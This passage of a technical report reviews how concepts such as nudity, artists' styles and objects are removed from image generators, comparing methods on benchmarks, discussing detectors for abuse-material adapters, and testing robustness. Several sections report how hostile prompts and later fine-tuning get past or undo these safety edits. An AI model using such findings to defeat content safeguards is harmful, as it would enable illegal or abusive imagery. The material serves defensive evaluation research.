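| Prompts for Van Gogh | 200 | Van Gogh in 16 | unlearning accuracy 92% |
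| Prompts for other styles | 1,000 | correct style in 870 | in-domain retention 87% |
| Objects in those pictures | 1,000 | correct object in 960 | cross-domain retention 96% |
| Hostile prompts | 150 | Van Gogh in 36 | attack success rate 24% |

Many papers average the first three scores, which gives 91.7 percent here. A model with perfect retention that still draws a Van Gogh for one in four prompts would get the same average, so the separate scores are more useful. In the real benchmark, UCE removed 94.3 percent of target objects, but afterwards the classifier recognised only 39.4 percent of the other objects.

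Image quality needs different measures. FID passes two sets of images through a network called Inception, which turns each image into a list of features. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two sets and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

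$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, averages of 2 and 4 with standard deviations of 3 and 2 give $(2-4)^2 + (3-2)^2 = 5$.

An FID score depends on the images used for comparison. The AdvUnlearn tests compared generated images with real ones, and the unedited model scored 16.70. *SAFREE* (2024), which introduced a method for steering a model away from unsafe prompts, used Stable Diffusion 1.4's own images as the reference, so the unedited model would score close to zero. Lee and colleagues appear to do the same, because they list no FID for the unedited model. An FID of 7 in their paper and one of 19 for AdvUnlearn therefore measure different things.

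The CLIP-Score is the cosine between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for the caption. Some papers multiply it by 100, so 0.31 and 31 are the same score. A blurry or distorted picture can still score well if it matches the caption.

### A classifier that does not recognise the styles

UnlearnCanvas was built around Stable Diffusion 1.5. Researchers first fine-tune that model on the benchmark's pictures so that it draws styles such as "Bricks" and "Winter" as the benchmark does, and they train the classifier to recognize the styles from the same pictures. A newer model draws these styles differently.

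*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* tested the classifier on four newer models before removing anything. The classifier recognised the requested object in 91 to 95 percent of images, but it recognised the requested style in only 2.1 percent for Flux, 4.0 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 5.3 and 6.1 percent for two versions of Infinity. Random guessing among 51 styles would be right about 2 percent of the time. An unedited Flux would therefore get an unlearning accuracy of about 98 percent for styles.

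The paper replaced the classifier with LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about images, and used only ten visually distinct styles. To check LLaVA, two people looked at 100 generated images and both saw the intended style in 89 of them. LLaVA recognised it in 84 of those 89, or 94.4 percent. This shows that LLaVA rarely misses a style that is clearly present, but the check did not measure how often LLaVA reports a style that is absent, which matters just as much after a removal.

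LLaVA also recognised the requested style in only 31.8 percent of the unedited Flux's images and 62.1 percent of Stable Diffusion 3.5's. People saw the style in about nine of ten images in the check, so those images may have been easier or the question simpler. Whatever the reason, an unedited Flux starts with an unlearning accuracy of about 68 percent. This changes how the results for Flux read:

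| Style removal on Flux | Unlearning accuracy | In-domain retention |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | about 68% | about 32% |
| UCE | 67.4% | 34.8% |
| BLOCK | 88.6% | 36.1% |

The unedited model's scores follow from the 31.8 percent. UCE did no better than leaving the model alone, although it appears to remove two thirds of the styles. BLOCK, the paper's own method, replaces one layer of the model and reduced the share of recognisable target styles from about 32 to 11 percent. Its retention was only 36 percent, but that is slightly higher than the unedited model's, so the test found no damage to other styles.

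### Detectors that disagree about nudity

Most papers detect nudity with NudeNet, which gives each exposed body part it finds a confidence score. Researchers choose which body parts count and the minimum score. Lee and colleagues flagged an image when any listed part scored above 0.45. They counted breasts and genitals for the full I2P set, but added buttocks and the anus for the hostile prompts, so the same image could be flagged under the second list but not the first.

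A different detector can reverse the ranking of two methods. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence that adds words to prompts instead of editing weights, tested several methods on I2P's 931 sexual prompts using both NudeNet and Q16, a classifier for a wider range of unsafe images. SLD-Max is the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion.

| Method | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by Q16 |
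|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 24.5% | 22.0% |
| RECE | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| SLD-Max | 5.2% | 4.3% |

RECE does better than SLD-Max when measured with NudeNet and far worse when measured with Q16. Both results can be right, because RECE removed only nudity, while SLD-Max also steers away from violence and other unsafe content. But Q16 is a poor measure of nudity. When Zhang and colleagues gave the unedited model hostile versions of the same prompts, the share of images flagged by NudeNet rose to 38.5 percent, while the share flagged by Q16 fell to 13.4 percent.

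Lee and colleagues used a language model that can read images as a second judge to rate each image's safety from 1 to 5. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, RECE tied for first among 13 models according to NudeNet but came third according to the language model. TraSCE, which steers a model as it runs, fell from fifth to eighth. ESD came twelfth both times, ahead of only the unedited model, so the clearest failures did not depend on which judge was used. The language model also has its own quirks, such as giving a picture of a nude marble-white statue the worst possible score.

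People also sometimes disagree about whether an image is unsafe. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three annotators labelled the same images as safe or unsafe. All three agreed on 81 percent of the 510 images that none of them had marked as uncertain. A difference of a few percentage points between two methods can therefore depend on what counts as unsafe.

### Opposite results for RECE and ESD

In 2026, Lee and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested RECE and ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the MMA-Diffusion prompts. Their results point in opposite directions:

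| | Lee and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 812 unique prompts |
| Detector | NudeNet, threshold 0.45 | another version of NudeNet, threshold not stated |
| Attack success rate, unedited model | 67.9% | 76.7% |
| Attack success rate, RECE | 0.4% | 32.0% |
| Attack success rate, ESD | 57.4% | 6.2% |

The different prompt sets cannot explain this, assuming the 812 prompts are the full thousand with repeats removed. Zhang and colleagues found that RECE failed on about 260 of the 812, while Lee and colleagues found that it failed on only four of the thousand. Zhang and colleagues found that ESD failed on about 50 of the 812. Even if it had also failed on the other 188, the total would be 238, far below the 574 that Lee and colleagues found.

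The threshold and the list of body parts cannot explain it either. A stricter threshold or a shorter list lowers every model's attack success rate, so neither could lower RECE's score and raise ESD's at the same time. The two groups also got similar results for the same unedited model on I2P's sexual prompts, 24.8 and 24.5 percent.

The most likely explanation is that the edited models were different. Lee and colleagues retrained the competing methods themselves, using their own broad list of nudity-related terms. This seems to have made RECE's edit much more aggressive than its developers intended. RECE's FID was about 1.5 times UCE's in Gong and colleagues' original tests but three times UCE's in Lee and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues chose defences partly because trained versions were available, so they probably tested a version of RECE closer to the original.

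The ESD results probably differ because of the choice between ESD-x, which changes only cross-attention, and the more thorough ESD-u. Lee and colleagues do not name the version they used for nudity, but their ESD model had the lowest FID of all the methods (3.91), which suggests a light edit such as ESD-x. *SAFREE* lists ESD as changing 94.65 percent of the model, which fits ESD-u. If Zhang and colleagues also used ESD-u, that would help explain their much lower attack success rate.

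Other measurements support the idea that the models differed. *EraseFlow* reports 11.0 percent for ESD on MMA-Diffusion, close to Zhang and colleagues' figure. For UCE, RECE's starting point, *EraseFlow* reports 37.8 percent and Lee and colleagues only 11.6. The gap for ESD also appears with other prompts. An earlier version of the DiSCO paper reports 22.3 percent for ESD on Ring-A-Bell, while Lee and colleagues report 75 and 79 percent on two versions of the set.

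These papers don't show whether RECE or ESD resists MMA-Diffusion better, because each name covers several different models. Comparisons within one paper are safer, if the researchers ran each method as its developers intended. Some findings also hold across papers. Both groups found less nudity with RECE than with ESD on ordinary I2P prompts. Against prompts tailored to the model, ESD did about as badly in Lee and colleagues' test (75 percent) as in the AdvUnlearn and *EraseFlow* tests.

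### What stronger removal costs

Lee and colleagues' comparison also shows how much RECE damaged the model's other images in reaching 0.4 percent. The table lists some of their results for nudity removal, with FID and CLIP-Score measured on 10,000 ordinary captions.

| Method | MMA-Diffusion | Tailored prompts | FID | CLIP-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 67.9% | 78.2% | – | 0.315 |
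| ESD | 57.4% | 74.7% | 3.91 | 0.313 |
| Concept Ablation | 7.0% | 43.0% | 9.03 | 0.316 |
| HiRM-S | 3.3% | 19.0% | 6.75 | 0.306 |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 9.8% | 11.33 | 0.293 |
| RECE | 0.4% | 21.8% | 29.65 | 0.277 |

RECE let through four of the thousand MMA-Diffusion prompts, while HiRM-S, which edits only the text encoder, let through 33. But RECE's FID was more than four times as high, and its images matched their captions less well. RECE also did no better than HiRM-S against tailored prompts. That test has only 142 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points either way, so the difference between the two methods is too small to matter.

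One method can beat another on both removal and image quality. HiRM-S removed more nudity than Concept Ablation and had a lower (better) FID. Among the methods that removed the most nudity, though, removing more came with worse images. A company that blocks nudity on a children's website might accept SalUn's lower image quality, but a company selling a general design tool probably would not.

RECE is not always so destructive. On the styles in UnlearnCanvas, it removed only 78.4 percent of targets but kept 97.6 percent of other styles recognisable. The balance between removing the target and preserving everything else therefore depends heavily on the target and the settings.

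The trade-off also appears in a test without hostile prompts. Lee and colleagues added noise while edited models were generating images, and checked whether ten removed objects and three removed styles came back. STEREO, which trains against hostile prompts, was best at keeping them out. A classifier recognised the target in 1.1 percent of its images, but accuracy on unrelated concepts was only 52.8 percent. With HiRM-S, the classifier recognised the target in 7.0 percent of images, and accuracy on unrelated concepts was 81.1 percent.

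Small differences between methods can also be due to chance. When Lee and colleagues ran their random-vector method, HiRM-R, with five random seeds, the share of nude images on I2P's sexual prompts ranged from 2.0 to 3.3 percent. A half-point advantage in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Auditing a model without generating images

All these tests require someone to generate the unwanted content and look for it. In the United States, generating child sexual abuse material is illegal whatever the purpose, so these tests can't legally be used for it. The need for a test is growing quickly. According to Zewe's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a US clearinghouse received more than 1.5 million reports of such AI-generated material in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024.

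In July 2026, MIT announced a way to look for this ability without producing any images. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, call it Gaussian probing. It examines LoRA adapters, small files that people train and share to specialise an open-weight model. The procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor loads an adapter into the model it was made for.
2. The model receives random noise and no prompt, and runs through its denoising steps. The software records the activations in selected layers but never turns the result into an image.
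3. The software averages the recordings over all steps and many samples of noise.
4. A simple classifier, trained on adapters of known types, decides which type the averaged activations most resemble.

If $\Delta$ is the adapter, $\nu_j$ one of $m$ noise samples and $H^{(t)}$ the activations at step $t$ of $T$, the averaged description is

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

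The idea is that training on one kind of image changes how the model processes any image, including random noise. To check this, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 adapters on harmless images and 1,000 on adult pornography, using several datasets for each group. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux, the probe separated pornographic from harmless datasets well but could hardly tell two harmless datasets apart, which suggests that it responds to the content and not to other features of the dataset. A simpler classifier that read the weights directly could also tell apart datasets within each group, so part of its success came from irrelevant clues.

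They then tested adapters specialised for abuse material, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. The probe identified all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for Flux. Its recall, the share of illegal adapters it caught, was therefore 100 percent, which Zewe less precisely calls accuracy. With samples this small, the true recall could be lower. Catching 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate of about 85 percent. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading the result as near-perfect detection in practice.

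False alarms may be the larger practical problem. The probe wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but 4.21 percent for Flux. Security and computing limits restricted the Flux test to four noise samples instead of 512. At the Flux rate, 100,000 harmless uploads would produce about 4,200 false alarms, and reviewers could not legally check them by generating images. Some of the pornographic adapters counted as false alarms may be real cases, since nobody knows exactly what images their makers used.

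Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, went a step further and did not run the model at all. Their method, from the UK AI Security Institute, reads the adapter's change to each cross-attention matrix and finds the direction in which it pushes the layer's output most strongly. In the simplest case, the change is

$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w a^{T}$$

where $a$ is the cue in the input that triggers the change, $w$ is the direction it adds to the output and $\gamma$ is its strength. The method recovers $w$ whatever the values of $\gamma$ and $a$, so changing the trigger word or scaling the adapter up or down should not hide what it adds.

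Africa and colleagues tested the method only on harmless stand-ins for illegal adapters, so whether it recognises real ones is still unknown. On 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it distinguished seven kinds of subject about as well as Gaussian probing, without needing a graphics card. It also separated adapters trained on children's, teenagers' and adults' faces almost perfectly. It would presumably flag an adapter trained on ordinary family photographs too, so a platform would need a further test for sexual content.

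Both techniques detect what someone has added to a model. Developers cannot yet use either one to check whether a concept is gone from the base model itself, because there is no adapter to examine and there are few base models with known answers to train a classifier on. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave that problem to future work. A developer who edits a base model therefore still has no direct way to confirm that the removal worked when the content is illegal to generate.

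## Applying the methods to newer model designs

A method built for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not apply to a newer model, even if the developer has the model's weights. These methods change specific parts, such as the cross-attention layers or a single CLIP encoder, and many newer models use different components instead.

### What changed after Stable Diffusion 1.4

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, a convolutional network with cross-attention layers. The text encoder runs once for each prompt, and every cross-attention layer uses the same text vectors at every denoising step. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 instead use a transformer, which divides the latent into patches and processes them in one sequence with the text tokens, so image and text attend to each other in the same layers. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* explains that each layer also updates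 the text vectors.

This is a problem for UCE because its formula uses the encoder's vector for "Van Gogh" as the input to every key and value matrix. In these models, the later layers receive vectors that have already mixed with the image. A developer can still apply the formula to the matrices that process text, or edit the embedding layers where the text enters, as Double Projections and OCE do on Flux. The result may depend heavily on which of these the developer edits.

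Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 also predict velocity instead of noise. Velocity is the direction in which the latent should move to get from noise to an image. This difference is easier to handle, because a developer can often use velocities in a loss written for noise.

The text encoders have changed as well. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has two CLIP-type encoders and the language model T5, while Flux.1 has one CLIP encoder and T5. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that in Flux.1, CLIP provides only a single vector summarising the prompt, while T5 provides the vectors for individual tokens. FLUX.2, a later model with 32 billion parameters, replaces both encoders with one large vision-language model from Mistral, so it has no CLIP encoder to edit.

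T5 is harder to work with than CLIP. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared T5's vector for "nude" with those of more than 30,000 other vocabulary entries and found that the closest three were "lean", "deer" and "girl". A method that finds related concepts by comparing word vectors would therefore produce poor matches. T5's output for a prompt also contains about 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's, so searching for hostile prompts during training takes a lot of computation.

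Infinity is an autoregressive generator that predicts an image piece by piece, from coarse to fine, with each prediction depending on the earlier ones. It does not denoise, so ESD's loss, which needs noise or velocity predictions, does not apply directly. But Infinity receives fixed text vectors through ordinary cross-attention, so in this respect it suits UCE better than Flux does.

### Fine-tuning Flux

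Fan and colleagues first checked whether Flux's joint attention still contains an identifiable link between a word and the image. When they zeroed the attention to the target word's tokens, the target disappeared from the picture. But slightly altering the word brought the target back, so they needed to train the model instead.

Their group's earlier method, EraseAnything (2025), trains small LoRA adapters for Flux. Its main loss is ESD's, with velocities in place of noise. Three further losses do the following:

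- One reduces the attention paid to the target's tokens. The software shuffles the words of the prompt during training so that the adapter does not simply learn a position.
- Another keeps the velocities for unrelated concepts unchanged. When the target is "nude", for example, it protects "girl".
- The last makes the target's attention features more like those of unrelated concepts and less like those of a synonym. A language model suggests the unrelated concepts, since T5's vectors are unreliable for this.

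*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes EraseAnything's training as two nested optimisation problems. EraseAnything++ instead gives preservation more weight during training whenever the preservation loss grows faster than a set tolerance.

Fan et al. and Lee et al. both compared EraseAnything with older methods they had adapted to Flux.1. Both used the I2P prompts, but Fan et al. counted body parts while Lee et al. counted images. All CLIP-Scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

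| Method on Flux.1 | Body parts, Fan and colleagues | CLIP-Score, Fan and colleagues | Images with nudity, Lee and colleagues | CLIP-Score, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 605 | 30.9 | 4.49% | 30.8 |
| UCE | 173 | 24.6 | 3.27% | 30.9 |
| ESD | 312 (ESD-u) | 28.1 | 2.93% | 30.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 344 | 29.1 | 1.83% | 30.2 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 30.2 | 2.64% | 30.5 |

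UCE removed the most and did by far the most damage in Fan and colleagues' test, but it removed the least and did no measurable damage in Lee and colleagues' test. Concept Ablation ranked last of the four methods in the first test and first in the second. The different ways of counting can't explain such a large difference in UCE's CLIP-Score, so the two groups must have produced quite different edits under the same name. When Lee and colleagues adapted ESD and Concept Ablation, they trained the layers that EraseAnything specifies, but they kept UCE's default settings. The claim that UCE does not work on Flux therefore applies only to a particular adaptation of UCE.

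The body-part totals also include armpits, bellies and feet, which account for 377 of the 605 detections in the unedited model. EraseAnything++ has a total of 182, slightly more than UCE's 173, but if we count only buttocks, breasts and genitals, the two methods tie at 58. EraseAnything++ has a CLIP-Score of 30.4, which gives it a clear advantage over this version of UCE.

EraseAnything++ has less of an advantage against hostile prompts. Fan and colleagues write that it had the lowest attack success rate on every test, but on Ring-A-Bell they report a rate of 22.9 percent for EraseAnything++ and 11.0 percent for ESD-x. Prompts tailored to the model still succeeded against it 68.8 percent of the time.

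### Moving an edited text encoder to Flux

Lee and colleagues edited a CLIP encoder with HiRM-R, the random-vector version of their method, then put it into Flux.1 without further training. They left T5 and the denoiser unchanged. On one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts, the attack success rate fell from 88.4 to 37.9 percent, or from 84 to 36 of 95 prompts. The CLIP-Score on ordinary captions did not change.

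This is a large effect for an encoder that supplies only one summary vector, but Flux uses that vector to adjust layers throughout the denoiser. The prompts may also exaggerate the effect. Ring-A-Bell was designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose only text encoder is CLIP, so its prompts may depend on CLIP more than ordinary prompts do. On I2P, the edited encoder lowered the share of images with nudity only from 4.49 to 3.23 percent. Diff-QuickFix's edited encoder transferred even less well, leaving the share at 4.44 percent.

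Editing the denoiser as well worked much better. On the same Ring-A-Bell set, EraseAnything alone let through 29.5 percent of the prompts, and adding the HiRM encoder reduced this to 3.2 percent, or three prompts. The CLIP-Score again stayed the same. Adding the encoder to Concept Ablation also reduced the rate to 3.2 percent, from 11.6 percent, so the gain does not depend on using a method built for Flux. On MMA-Diffusion, however, adding HiRM to Concept Ablation raised the attack success rate from 3.2 to 4.4 percent.

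TEA also edits the T5 text encoder. To remove nudity, a language model first writes 50 explicit prompts and five harmless versions of each. A small network called a discriminator then learns to tell the token vectors of the explicit prompts from those of the harmless ones, while T5 learns to make them indistinguishable. Another loss keeps the harmless prompts' vectors close to their original values.

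Farashah and colleagues apply this training to every word in the prompt, not just the explicit ones. In T5, unlike in CLIP, a token's vector can also contain information about the words after it. Even in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP, MMA-Diffusion attacks succeeded 28.3 percent of the time after training on only the explicit words, compared with 1.2 percent after training on all the words.

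On Stable Diffusion 3.5, editing all the encoders lowered the average attack success rate over three sets of hostile prompts from 42.8 to 7.5 percent, and the CLIP-Score from 32.3 to 31.1. When Farashah and colleagues moved the edited encoders to Flux.1 without retraining, attack success rates fell on all three sets, but 48.1 percent of the Ring-A-Bell prompts still succeeded. Editing both T5 and CLIP therefore does not guarantee that a removal will transfer, because a different denoiser can respond differently to the same vectors.

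### Replacing the layer between the encoder and the generator

BLOCK, the method from *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, changes the layer that converts the encoder's output into the format the generator uses. It leaves the encoders and the attention layers unchanged. The four models in the paper, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux.1 and two sizes of Infinity, all have such a layer. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 also have a small network that processes the summary vector, and the researchers found that they had to replace this network too.

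The replacement is a transcoder, a network that reproduces a layer's output using features that are mostly inactive. For an input vector $x$, it computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{y}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The list $z$ has 16 times as many entries as $x$, one for each feature. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is what one feature adds to the output $\hat{y}$. A developer uses the transcoder as follows:

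1. The text encoder processes a large set of prompts, and the software records what goes into the original layer and what comes out. The paper used 17,600 prompts for the main layer and 330,000 for the summary network. The image generator does not have to run.
2. The transcoder learns to reproduce the recorded outputs. Additional losses encourage it to use features that would otherwise stay inactive.
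3. The developer enters the target's name and notes which features become active for its tokens.
4. The software pairs each of those features with one that is active for the empty prompt, and rewrites its column so that the target produces the empty prompt's output.

If the target's feature $i$ is paired with the empty prompt's feature $j$, the new column is

$$w_i' = \frac{z_\varnothing^{(j)}}{z_t^{(i)}+\varepsilon}\,w_j$$

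where $z_t^{(i)}$ and $z_\varnothing^{(j)}$ are the strengths of the two features, $w_j$ is the old column of feature $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose that feature $i$ has strength 2 for the target, and that feature $j$ has strength 0.5 for the empty prompt and the column (4, 0). The new column is (1, 0). At strength 2 it contributes (2, 0), exactly what the empty prompt's feature contributes.

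If another word uses feature $i$ at strength 4, its contribution becomes (4, 0), whatever the feature meant for that word before. BLOCK therefore depends on the transcoder giving different concepts different features. When the researchers trained the transcoder on only five of their ten styles, BLOCK's removal score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 was 71 percent for those five but only 53 percent for the others. The unedited model would score about 38 percent, because LLaVA often fails to recognise a style even when it hasn't been removed.

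The results for objects are easier to interpret because LLaVA recognises nearly all of them in the unedited models' images. Each of the last three columns of the table gives the unlearning accuracy first, then the accuracy on other objects. LOCOEDIT is Basu and colleagues' closed-form edit, here limited to the most influential attention layers.

| Model | Objects recognised before editing | UCE | LOCOEDIT | BLOCK |
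|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.3% | 84.5% / 82.2% | 37.9% / 85.8% | 68.0% / 93.0% |
| Flux.1 | 95.3% | 87.5% / 82.3% | 35.8% / 91.2% | 93.2% / 96.6% |
| Infinity-2B | 95.6% | 72.5% / 69.3% | 85.7% / 68.1% | 91.2% / 84.5% |
| Infinity-8B | 96.4% | 75.4% / 69.4% | 88.7% / 70.5% | 90.2% / 95.7% |

BLOCK has the best figures on three of the four models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE removed more, leaving the target recognisable in about 16 percent of images compared with BLOCK's 32 percent. BLOCK hardly affected the other objects, while UCE reduced how often they were recognisable by 12 percentage points. A developer who must remove a dangerous object might reasonably prefer UCE's result. The researchers also ran EraseAnything on the same model. It removed 65.3 percent of target objects and kept 88.2 percent of the others recognisable, slightly worse than BLOCK on both measures.

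For nudity on Flux.1, the paper reports 153 detected body parts with BLOCK, 173 with UCE and 199 with EraseAnything. The UCE and EraseAnything figures match Fan and colleagues' exactly, so the researchers probably copied them rather than rerunning those methods. BLOCK's lead over UCE here is too small to mean much, though its image quality was much better.

Hostile prompts remain a weakness. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, BLOCK lowered the attack success rate from 58 to 25 percent on Ring-A-Bell and from 61 to 37 percent on MMA-Diffusion. On tests with the same names, TEA lowered the rates from 38 to 6 percent and from 43 to 5 percent, respectively. The two groups' set-ups differed, since the starting rates are different, but TEA's reductions are proportionally so much larger that it looks like the stronger defence for nudity on this model.

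### Ten removals in a row

A company will rarely know from the start every concept it needs to remove. The researchers therefore removed up to ten styles or objects from each model, either together or one after another. They scored each result by averaging the removal rate with the mean of the two retention rates.

Removal order doesn't affect BLOCK's result. Each removal rewrites only the columns for its own features, so ten separate removals give the same transcoder as one combined removal. BLOCK's score declined gradually and was still above 70 percent after ten objects. UCE and LOCOEDIT calculate each edit from weights already changed by earlier edits, so their errors accumulate. On Flux.1, both had lost about 15 to 20 points by the tenth object. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity-8B, LOCOEDIT lost more than 30 points.

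A company that owns the model can avoid part of this problem by keeping the original weights. When a new request arrives, the company can add the concept to its list and calculate one UCE edit for the whole list, which takes well under a minute. In the paper, UCE did better when it removed the concepts together, but BLOCK's advantage still grew as the list got longer.

BLOCK's slowest step is training the transcoder, which a developer must repeat for each new model. On data-centre graphics cards, this took about 11 minutes for Infinity-2B, 90 for Flux.1 and 101 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. After that, each removal took about a second or less. The transcoder also slows down image generation, adding between 0.17 seconds per image on Infinity-2B and 0.60 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. UCE adds no generation time, which could matter to a service that generates millions of images a day. But the paper describes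 BLOCK's change as permanent even when users have the weights.

### Closed models and unknown designs

For a model's owner, most of these obstacles are engineering problems. The owner knows which encoders the model uses, where the text enters and what the network predicts, and can try several adaptations of a method and keep the best. Size isn't much of an obstacle either, since UCE took half a second per concept on Flux.1, which has 12 billion parameters.

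Some methods depend less on the model's design. *FlowErase-RL* uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates images and receives rewards for avoiding the target and for drawing unrelated prompts well. The rewards depend on the finished images rather than on any particular layer, so a developer could use the same approach on a model without cross-attention. The paper reports that the method also works on designs other than Flux.

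HiRM, TEA and BLOCK would be harder to apply to a model that reads the prompt and produces the image in a single network, because all three rely on a separate text encoder or on the layer that follows it. The owner of a single-network model would have to intervene elsewhere, and the results on Flux and Infinity give little indication of how well that would work.

Lee and colleagues could move their encoder to Flux.1 because Flux's developers had used a compatible CLIP encoder and published the model's weights. If a company does not disclose a model's design, an outsider cannot tell whether an edited encoder would fit or which layer a formula should change. Even with a full description of the design, an outsider would still need access to the weights to edit them.

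## Whether the removal lasts once the weights are public

Anyone who downloads an edited model can edit it again. How long a removal lasts depends on whether a user can swap the edited part for the original, whether ordinary training for another purpose brings the concept back, and whether the removal deleted what the model had learned or only made it harder to reach.

### Swapping back the edited part

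If the original weights are public, anyone can run them instead of the edited ones, whether the edit was to the denoiser or the text encoder. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) lists weights from before the removal among the known ways to recover a concept.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, which introduced BLOCK, describes BLOCK's change to the model as "non-removable even under white-box access". The paper argues that a user can detach a separate safety module but not the layer that BLOCK replaces, because the model needs that layer to run, and that installing a different text encoder does not undo the change. Both points are correct, but they rule out only two ways of getting the concept back. The original weights of every model edited in the paper were already public, so someone who wants the removed concept can use the unedited model.

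The claim could mean more for a model whose original weights never leave the company, but the paper offers little evidence for it even then, because all its robustness tests use hostile prompts. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports training a BLOCK model further to see whether the concept returns. The appendix describes two of the robustness tests in more detail and states that they are not "comprehensive robustness guarantees".

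The prompt tests already suggest that the unsafe concept is still in the generator. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, prompts from the UnlearnDiff test produced it 64 percent of the time before the edit and 35 percent after. This is unsurprising, since BLOCK leaves most of the generator's weights unchanged.

The paper's overview of methods also labels UCE, ESD and MACE "permanent". It gives Receler the same label, although the paper says users can remove Receler's add-on modules. "Permanent" here seems to mean roughly that the change is inside the model, which is a much weaker property than surviving later training.

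### Concepts that return by accident

Many people who download an image model train it further, usually to add a subject or a style. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unstable Unlearning* that this training can bring back removed concepts, even when the new images are unrelated to them. They called this concept resurgence.

They tested seven removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. After each removal, they trained the model on other concepts of the same kind, such as pictures of different celebrities after removing 100 celebrities. The table shows how often version 1.4 produced the removed concepts before and after this training, for four of the methods. The unsafe content was violence, self-harm, hate and harassment. EraseDiff is another fine-tuning method.

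| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

UCE's results barely changed. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest this is because its formula maps the name directly to a more general concept, such as "a person". The result for unsafe content is less impressive than it looks, because UCE had removed so little of that content that little could return.

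Some removed concepts also came back in response to prompts that didn't mention them. After the later training, a model prompted for an aeroplane sometimes drew a car, which was one of the removed objects. This happened with ESD, MACE, UCE and a fourth method, SDD, on at least one task each.

To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified denoiser consisting of a single weight matrix. Suppose that the removal was perfect, so that the matrix no longer responds along the concept's directions. When training resumes, the part of the gradient (the push on the weights) that lies along those directions has a size of at least

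$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ runs from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise, and $\gamma$ measures how much the new training's directions overlap with the concept's. If the concept lies along (1, 0) and the new training pushes along (0.6, 0.8), then $\gamma$ is 0.6² = 0.36. At a noise level where $\alpha_t$ is 0.75, the minimum is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The new training therefore brings the concept back, even though no training image shows it.

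Suriyakumar and colleagues' formula guarantees some return of the concept only when every direction of the new training overlaps with it. They conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable, which is a stronger claim. They define $\gamma$ as the smallest overlap among all the directions, so a single direction at right angles to the concept makes $\gamma$ zero, and the formula then guarantees nothing. They also note that the analysis may not extend to real, nonlinear models.

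In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) used each of four methods to try to remove Van Gogh's style and, separately, golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then trained each of the eight resulting models in stages on images of other things. The removed concept returned in three models and did not return in four. In the eighth, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) had failed to remove the golf ball.

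After ESD-u, golf balls came back almost at once and Van Gogh's style returned about halfway through the training. After ESD-x, golf balls took longer and the style did not return. Aladawi and colleagues suggest this is because ESD-u changes the same weights that ordinary fine-tuning updates, while ESD-x changes only cross-attention. If they are right, nudity may also return more easily after removal, because ESD's developers chose ESD-u for that task.

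Aladawi and colleagues also propose a remedy, an extra training step of about six minutes before release. It kept Van Gogh's style from returning after ESD-u, though the classifier recognised the style in up to 28.6 percent of images, just under the 30 percent they had set as the threshold for a return. For golf balls, the step delayed the return after ESD-u but made no difference after ESD-x.

### The effect of teaching a model one dog

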